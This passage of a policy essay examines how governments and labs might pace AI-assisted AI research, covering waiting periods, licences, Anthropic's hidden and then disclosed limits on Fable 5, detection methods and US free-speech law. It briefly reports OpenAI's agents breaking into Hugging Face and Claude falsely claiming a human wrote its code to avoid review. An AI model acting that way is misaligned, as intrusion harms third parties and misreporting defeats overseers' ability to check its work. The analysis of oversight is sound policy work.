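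Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its own safety threshold. Nolan reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the company might have reached the critical level at which it had pledged to pause development, but OpenAI did not confirm this. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer still writes its own thresholds.

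Thresholds based on a single model's abilities miss narrow tools. A laboratory could own fifty optimisers that together double its pace of research, even if none came close to replacing a researcher. A threshold based on the laboratory's overall pace would capture their combined effect, but also progress unrelated to AI tools. Ordinary users would notice little until a company crossed a threshold. They might then wait longer for a new model or get a more restricted version.

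### Moving resources out of the riskiest research

IFP proposed a different consequence in August 2026, in response to the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed. The signatories want "the option to buy time", but they don't specify which activities to slow, when, or what companies should do instead.

IFP calls the term "pacing" vague. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. IFP would pace certain research activities instead. Regulators would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. A laboratory that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, which could include serving customers, building applications such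 as AlphaFold, making AI models safer, or preparing society for their effects.

Suppose a laboratory devotes 60% of its computing power to agents that search for better training methods. After it passes the threshold, it might cut that share to 20% and divide the freed computing power between customers and safety research. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Users might benefit, because more computing power would go to the products they use.

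The proposal appeals politically mainly because people with different expectations can accept the same threshold. Those who think automated research will never become dangerous give up little by agreeing to act if it does, and those who expect a runaway get a commitment in advance instead of a hurried reaction after a disaster. IFP fears such a reaction could bring draconian measures like the proposed ban on new data centres.

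But IFP leaves much of the design open, including which research activities to cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go. Moving resources into AI applications could also defeat the purpose, because chip-layout optimisers and programs that speed up training kernels are AI applications too. A laboratory could transfer staff from its general research agents to these tools, report that it had moved into applications, and still help build a prohibited system. The thresholds would have to cover even narrow tools for AI research while exempting applications in medicine or logistics.

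### Waiting periods

A regulator could let a company finish a new model but require it to wait before using the model in further AI research. Amodei (2026) proposes such a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of a framework for legislation. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable.

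Anthropic is voluntarily experimenting with a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it promises not to use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The promise doesn't restrict safety research or the use of older models for capabilities research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would delay an uncontrollable system by 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if six generations of models separate it from today's systems and all progress stops during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same.

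Progress would continue during each wait, though, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) both try to account for this.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
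|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The later milestones are delayed by more than the length of one wait because the delays accumulate. Each generation is developed with help from a slightly weaker research assistant, so it arrives later and delays the next. The two analyses broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

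These delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. If the effect stayed proportional, which neither analysis shows, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a waiting period of nearly six months. Still, a waiting period seems to achieve more than postponing a training run. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

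A statute requiring a delay before a model is used would have to specify when the delay begins, since developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, but could continue training it in the meantime. The rule would apply only above a minimum level of capability, so that harmless models are exempt, and the auditor could end the waiting period early in an emergency.

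This rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it would stop employees from using the new model even to write emails. It is also easier to check, because an auditor only has to find out whether anyone used the model outside safety testing. Under Anthropic's version, somebody has to decide which research was aimed at capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. A 14-day wait is predictable, and outside evaluators could help to make it verifiable. Anthropic has begun to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's.

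None of these waits would apply to a narrow optimiser, because it doesn't advance the frontier, so its developer could use it the day it was finished. Amodei wants such tools exempt. He describes using AI to speed up calculations on chips or to write code for filtering data as "mundane and unremarkable", and reserves the speed limit for work closer to full recursive self-improvement. A wait would affect ordinary users little if it restricted only AI research, but more if the law also kept customers from using a new model for anything until the period ended.

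### Licences for the use

A licence could cover everyday work that a waiting period does not, including research with old models and small tools. An AI version of California's milling-machine law could require a licence to use AI systems to develop general-purpose models on a large project. The licence would specify the user, the project and the scale.

The permitted user would be a company, with a named executive responsible for compliance. The permit would not cover its customers or business partners. An applicant would have to show that it could protect its models and algorithms from theft, in line with Clymer and colleagues' fourth recommendation.

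The applicant would describe the model it meant to build and what AI would do in the project. As one of their metrics, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies keep a list of the actions that AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, including none. The applicant could use the same format. A permit might let agents run small experiments alone and write code for employees to check, but forbid them to start a large training run or alter the software that monitors them.

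A project's scale would be the total computation used for experiments, generating data and training over twelve months. A sensible starting point might be 10^25 FLOP, roughly what 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a year of ordinary training. The count has to cover the whole project because the final training run is only a small part of the total. Affiliated companies would have to combine their totals, and a company whose project exceeded the scale its permit allowed would need a new permit.

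| User and activity | Permit needed? |
|---|---|
| An accountant prepares tax returns with a general assistant | No, since this is not AI development |
| A hospital uses AI-written code to train an X-ray program | No, since the program is narrow |
| A university group uses AI to look for better training methods, with 50 H100 chips | No, since it stays far below the threshold |
| A company sells a search tool for training methods | Not for selling it, but buyers with large projects need one |
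| A frontier laboratory uses its own coding assistant on its next general model | Yes |
| The same laboratory uses a small optimiser on that model | Yes, whatever the optimiser's size |

The licence's main advantage is that it covers the last case. It applies to the small optimiser because it depends on the size of the project, whatever the size of the tool. It would also cover a laboratory that builds its own tools and so has no seller to request an end-user undertaking from it.

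The main gap is that the university group could find a 4x compute multiplier with small models and publish it, and a frontier laboratory could use the result without having done any of the research. Lowering the threshold enough to stop this would bring thousands of academics into the system. It may be better to make permit holders report any large multiplier, wherever it came from, before they use it in a major training run. The regulator could then lower the compute cap in time, though it would have no control over developers without a permit.

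A regulator could vary its scrutiny of licensed uses according to how closely people supervise the AI. A company could simply notify the regulator if its employees review everything the AI produces, but it would need individual approval, with a safety case, if agents run research projects alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Tiered scrutiny would spare ordinary coding assistance much of the burden of a blanket ban.

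Most people would never apply for a permit. They might pay somewhat more for AI products and wait longer for new models if applications delayed research. Companies just above the threshold would bear a heavier burden, because the paperwork would take a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's or Google's.

A licence also fits poorly with one of IFP's criteria for early policy, which is to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. An agency that decides who may automate research could favour one company or punish another for political reasons. Amodei sees a similar danger in letting the government block models, and wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary, secretive decisions. For licences, such a process could include fixed deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal.

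The lighter treatment for reviewed work would also give companies a reason to exaggerate how much their employees check. If programmers routinely approve code without reading it, a laboratory could run largely unsupervised research having only notified the regulator.

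## Can this use be detected and restricted in practice?

Licences, waiting periods and bans all depend on somebody noticing when a company uses AI to develop AI. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to detect this use among its customers and limit how much its newest model would help them, but it had to change the method within two days.

### What Anthropic limited

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, so the company added classifiers, programs that check each request and flag those on restricted topics. The topics included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier language models.

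Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original wording, which listed as examples of restricted work building the systems that run pretraining, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

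When a request about malware triggered a classifier, Fable notified the user and passed the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. If a request was about frontier model development, Fable would still answer it, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without notifying the user. It could, for example, alter the request or adjust the network's internal activity as it ran.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the restriction. First, Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It was especially concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Second, its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a classifier would work even against customers who ignored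 the terms. After the policy became public, a spokesperson also cited national security, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026): the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that runs them at full speed, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

Each reason would justify a different restriction. If the danger is faster AI development, the limit should apply to anyone who causes it, including Anthropic's own researchers. A ban on competing models covers careful and reckless rivals alike. The national security argument covers only foreign adversaries and those who work for them. A law against prohibited systems would need a different target, because most competing models would be legal and the provider itself might be building an illegal one.

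The restriction was also a precaution. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

### The backlash and the change

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Goldman (2026) collects these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

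Other critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Even the visible safeguards interfered with testing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8, and Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos. Testers can report a switch they know about, but if the limit were hidden, they would mistake a lower score for a weaker model. Users also couldn't ask Anthropic to correct a mistaken flag they never learned about.

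In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, some of them perhaps commercial, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but that keeping the restriction secret was a serious mistake. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as consistent with Anthropic's position, but not the limit on model development.

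Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and customers who connect their own software to Fable would receive a refusal and a reason. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed it to release the model quickly with few false positives (innocent requests that a classifier flags). It warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

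A developer subject to the visible limit still has a capable assistant. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real programming problems, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The gap was wider on the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, where they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. Losing Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 may therefore slow a rival's work on a model somewhat but won't stop it.

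### Should the leading company restrict itself instead?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction, so that the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. He said Anthropic had done the opposite, and that this would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

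Howard's conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale, and a rival whose own model scores 95 uses the best one to build a model that scores 105. The frontier has advanced by five points, even though the leading company obeyed the rule. The rival now has to stop, but the former leader can use the new model to build a better one still. The rule would prevent any one company from staying far ahead, but might not slow the companies as a group. A company would also have a strong reason not to release its best model, since releasing it would help rivals while the rule restrained the company itself.

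Howard's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release, and estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development two months later. Making the limit visible did not address this complaint, and neither did the appeals to the terms of service and national security. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but it is not a neutral judge of that. The 14-day wait it announced in November gave Howard a small part of what he had asked for.

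### Do later models keep the limit?

Several AI models restrict some requests for help with AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM [large language model] development tasks" among the requests that both models pass to a weaker model. The examples now include writing kernels for certain non-standard chips, which fits the national security argument better than the worry about acceleration. Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers, but Opus 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

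Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, puts such refusals in their own category and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals even if the model has produced no output, and says this disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

It is less clear whether the next version, Fable 5.2, limits help with model development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) distinguishes the two models by Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which does not settle the question.

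### Why most flags could be wrong

The 0.03% estimate shows how few requests the classifier would affect, but not how many of those it would flag correctly. In the following example, every figure except the 0.03% is invented.

The classifier flags 0.03% of requests, or 3,000 out of 10 million. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million are prohibited and that the classifier catches 90 of them. Then only 90 of the 3,000 flags (3%) are correct, and the other 2,910 are false positives.

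Yet this classifier wrongly flags only 2,910 of the 9,999,900 innocent requests, or about 3 in 10,000. Anthropic's help page lists this category among those with the company's lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That could be true even if most of the flags were wrong, because innocent requests vastly outnumber prohibited ones. If 2,000 of the 10 million requests were prohibited and the classifier caught 1,800, then 60% of its 3,000 flags would be correct. So the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the prohibited use is, which a regulator would be trying to find out.

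The harm from a false flag depends on how the provider responds to it. Mistakenly switching an innocent user to Opus 4.8 gives them a somewhat worse answer, and a provider can reasonably accept 2,910 such mistakes in 10 million requests. Closing accounts or starting criminal investigations on the same evidence would be indefensible. Staff could review the flags first, but at ten minutes each, they would need 500 hours to check all 3,000 and find the 90 correct ones.

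Classifiers can improve. At launch, Fable's safeguards flagged the question "What is protein?" *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. If the company could cut flags for model development by the same proportion without losing any correct ones, the illustration would have 450 flags, 20% of them correct.

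But biology shows the limits of this approach. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable still isn't usable for professional biology research and drug development, because it doesn't answer dual-use requests on subjects such as virology and molecular design. Model development may be even harder to restrict, because the same training program can serve a legal project or a prohibited one. A classifier could recognise frontier training code almost perfectly and still fail to distinguish legal projects from prohibited ones.

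Examining customers would make more sense than examining single requests. If a provider served 100,000 organisations and fewer than 0.1% of them sent the relevant traffic, its staff would have fewer than 100 customers to review. They could ask each one what it was building and whether it had a permit, much as the seller of a pill press has to identify the buyer. A university group that studies large-scale training might trigger the classifier every day, but it could explain its work once and then carry on.

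This method reduces users' privacy. The classifiers already check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a flag may come from text the user never typed. To judge a project, the provider would also have to store requests and combine them over weeks or months. Many businesses would object because those requests contain their private code and plans.

### Four places to apply a restriction

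Besides the provider, a regulator could look for the use of AI to develop AI at the data centre, in the developer's own records and in the final training run, each of which would provide different evidence.

| Place | What an inspector can learn there | What the inspector is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider | What customers ask for, and how often | Use of downloaded models, the purpose of many requests, and the provider's own work unless the rule covers it |
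| The data centre | How many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them | What the computation is for, and any tool too small to stand out |
| The developer's records | Which tools employees and agents used, on which project, and with whose approval | Anything that the company doesn't record or hand over |
| The final training run | Whether the run exceeds a compute cap | Nearly everything the tools contributed beforehand |

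The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one of the most detailed plans for inspecting data centres. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor how they are used. Possible methods include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to check that they give the declared results. The American rule on remote access to chips is much less demanding, but it already requires some data centres to identify their largest customers.

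These methods suit a compute cap because large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for more than nine months. But the same measurements reveal little about how tools are used. An assistant that writes a training program does the same kind of computation as one that writes billing software. A small optimiser is even harder to detect, since a developer could train one with 10^22 FLOP on 100 chips in about three days.

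The developer's records are the best evidence of how it used its tools. A laboratory normally keeps code histories, lists of experiments, budgets and logs of what its agents did. Anthropic needed such records to estimate Claude's share of its research. An auditor could use the same kinds of records to check a permit's conditions, such as a rule that a person must approve each large training run.

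However, the company controls those records, and AI systems now write some of them. Anthropic's system card describes an incident in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. An auditor who relied on that claim would have counted the code as human work. Automatic logs that the agent can't edit would be more trustworthy than its own descriptions of its work.

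Inspectors can also compare a company's experiment logs with measurements from its data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10^26 operations in a month of ordinary training. If the logs account for only 7 × 10^25, the company would have to explain the remaining 30%, which may have an innocent cause such as idle machines.

Scher and colleagues recognise that monitoring chips alone can't detect all banned research. Their draft therefore also has governments track researchers with the relevant skills and allows inspectors to interview them. Employees know what a project is for, which electricity measurements can't show. But this monitoring is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it requires employees to speak honestly about work their employer may want to protect.

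A rule is easiest to enforce at the final training run, but that is the least useful point for restricting tools. By then the developer has already had most of the benefit of the tools, and it keeps everything it learned even if it has to stop the run. A use restriction therefore has to rely mainly on the developer's records, checked against information from the provider and the data centre.

### When a company uses its own tools

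A company's use of its own tools is hard to restrict because the company is both provider and customer. In June, Anthropic wrote the policy, built the classifiers and decided who was subject to them. Its staff could use a version of the model without Fable's added safeguards.

Detection is easier inside a laboratory than among the public because the use is more common there, so a larger share of flags are correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a capabilities team sends 10,000 requests and 6,000 of them concern model development. A classifier that catches 90% of those flags 5,400. Even if it also wrongly flagged 10% of the other 4,000 requests, a far higher error rate than in the earlier illustration, 5,400 of its 5,800 flags, or 93%, would be correct.

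The difficulty is giving an independent auditor access to a company's internal AI use. A regulator could require the company to run the same classifiers on its employees' requests and its agents' work, and to give the results to the auditor. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators some access of this kind, but it redacted much of the evidence in METR's published assessment. An auditor would need the legal power to see the unredacted evidence and to report violations to the regulator without the company's permission.

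Those powers would also expose trade secrets, because the records would show which experiments had worked and might describe valuable compute multipliers. An auditor who leaked the records would spread the improvements that the rule was meant to contain, so the regulator would have to protect its files about as well as the laboratory protects its weights.

### Models that anyone can download

Downloadable models present the opposite difficulty from use inside a laboratory, where one company controls everything. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no company controls its use. Users run the model on their own machines, so no provider sees their requests and there is no account to close. Fable's classifiers work only because Anthropic runs them alongside the model on computers it controls.

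A regulator can still look for the chips and records of a laboratory that uses a downloaded model on a large project. The laboratory has to keep its chips somewhere, and its records will show which tools its staff used. The licence described earlier would cover the project whether the model came from a provider or from a public website.

Small projects fall below the licence's threshold, and if they use a downloaded model, neither a provider nor a data-centre inspector is likely to notice them. A government could try to prevent this only before publication, by restricting which models developers may release. It can lift that restriction later, but it can't recall a published model. Restricting publication is more likely to conflict with freedom of speech.

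### What US free-speech law allows

The First Amendment limits how the US government can regulate speech. It does not bind private companies, so Anthropic was free to decide which questions Fable would answer. If Congress ordered every provider to adopt the same restriction, courts would have to decide whether the order was constitutional.

American courts have treated computer code partly as speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted publishing the software online as export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rule. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment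 protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

A third court applied that distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program for breaking the encryption on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

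The distinction determines how hard a law is to defend. If a law targets speech because of its subject or message, the government generally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most such laws fail. A law that targets conduct and restricts speech only incidentally faces an easier test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

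Training a large model looks much more like conduct than publishing a paper does, because it uses chips and electricity and produces a working system. The Supreme Court has never recognised a First Amendment right to carry out an experiment, and federal law already requires laboratories to register before they work with certain dangerous pathogens. A laboratory could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court treated the creation of information as speech, and argue that training creates information in the form of weights. But the same opinion allows laws aimed at conduct to burden speech incidentally, so a limit on very large training runs would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

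A ban on publishing or teaching better training methods would be much harder to defend. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on the order, so it is a weak precedent even for nuclear weapons, let alone for a training method with many peaceful uses.

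Congress might be able to forbid people from advising an AI project that they know is illegal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects. The ban covered only help given in coordination with those groups or under their direction, so people remained free to speak independently. Courts may be less willing to defer to the government, though, when the project is a domestic company.

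An order that made AI providers refuse questions about large-scale training would raise a different problem, one of free speech, because it singles out a topic. Courts have not settled whether a model's answer is anybody's speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Even if the output has no protection, users could claim a right to receive information. A duty to stop serving a customer after a regulator's notice would be legally safer, because it depends on what that customer is doing and leaves everyone else free to ask the same questions.

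It is also uncertain whether published weights express ideas. The claim is weaker for weights than for source code, because people can read code and learn from it, while nobody can read a trillion numbers as an explanation of anything. But researchers share weights in order to study them, and a ban on publication would prevent that exchange.

A rule on conduct would therefore have to describe an act, as the project licence does when it requires a permit above a fixed amount of computation. The threshold would help in court because an official can apply it without judging the ideas involved. A standard such as the draft treaty's, which covers research that would "materially advance" superintelligence, would require that judgment. If such a standard carried criminal penalties, people could also object that they can't tell in advance what it forbids.

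The permit system should have definite criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review. Courts expect these protections when a licence restricts speech, following *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A permit for conduct may not need them, but companies would probably argue that the permit restricts their researchers' speech, and including the protections would weaken that argument. It would also help if Congress recorded its evidence that automated research is dangerous and explained why disclosure alone would not be enough.

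Such a law would leave people free to publish, teach and discuss any training method, including those they would need a permit to use on a large project. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also means the law would not cover published compute multipliers.
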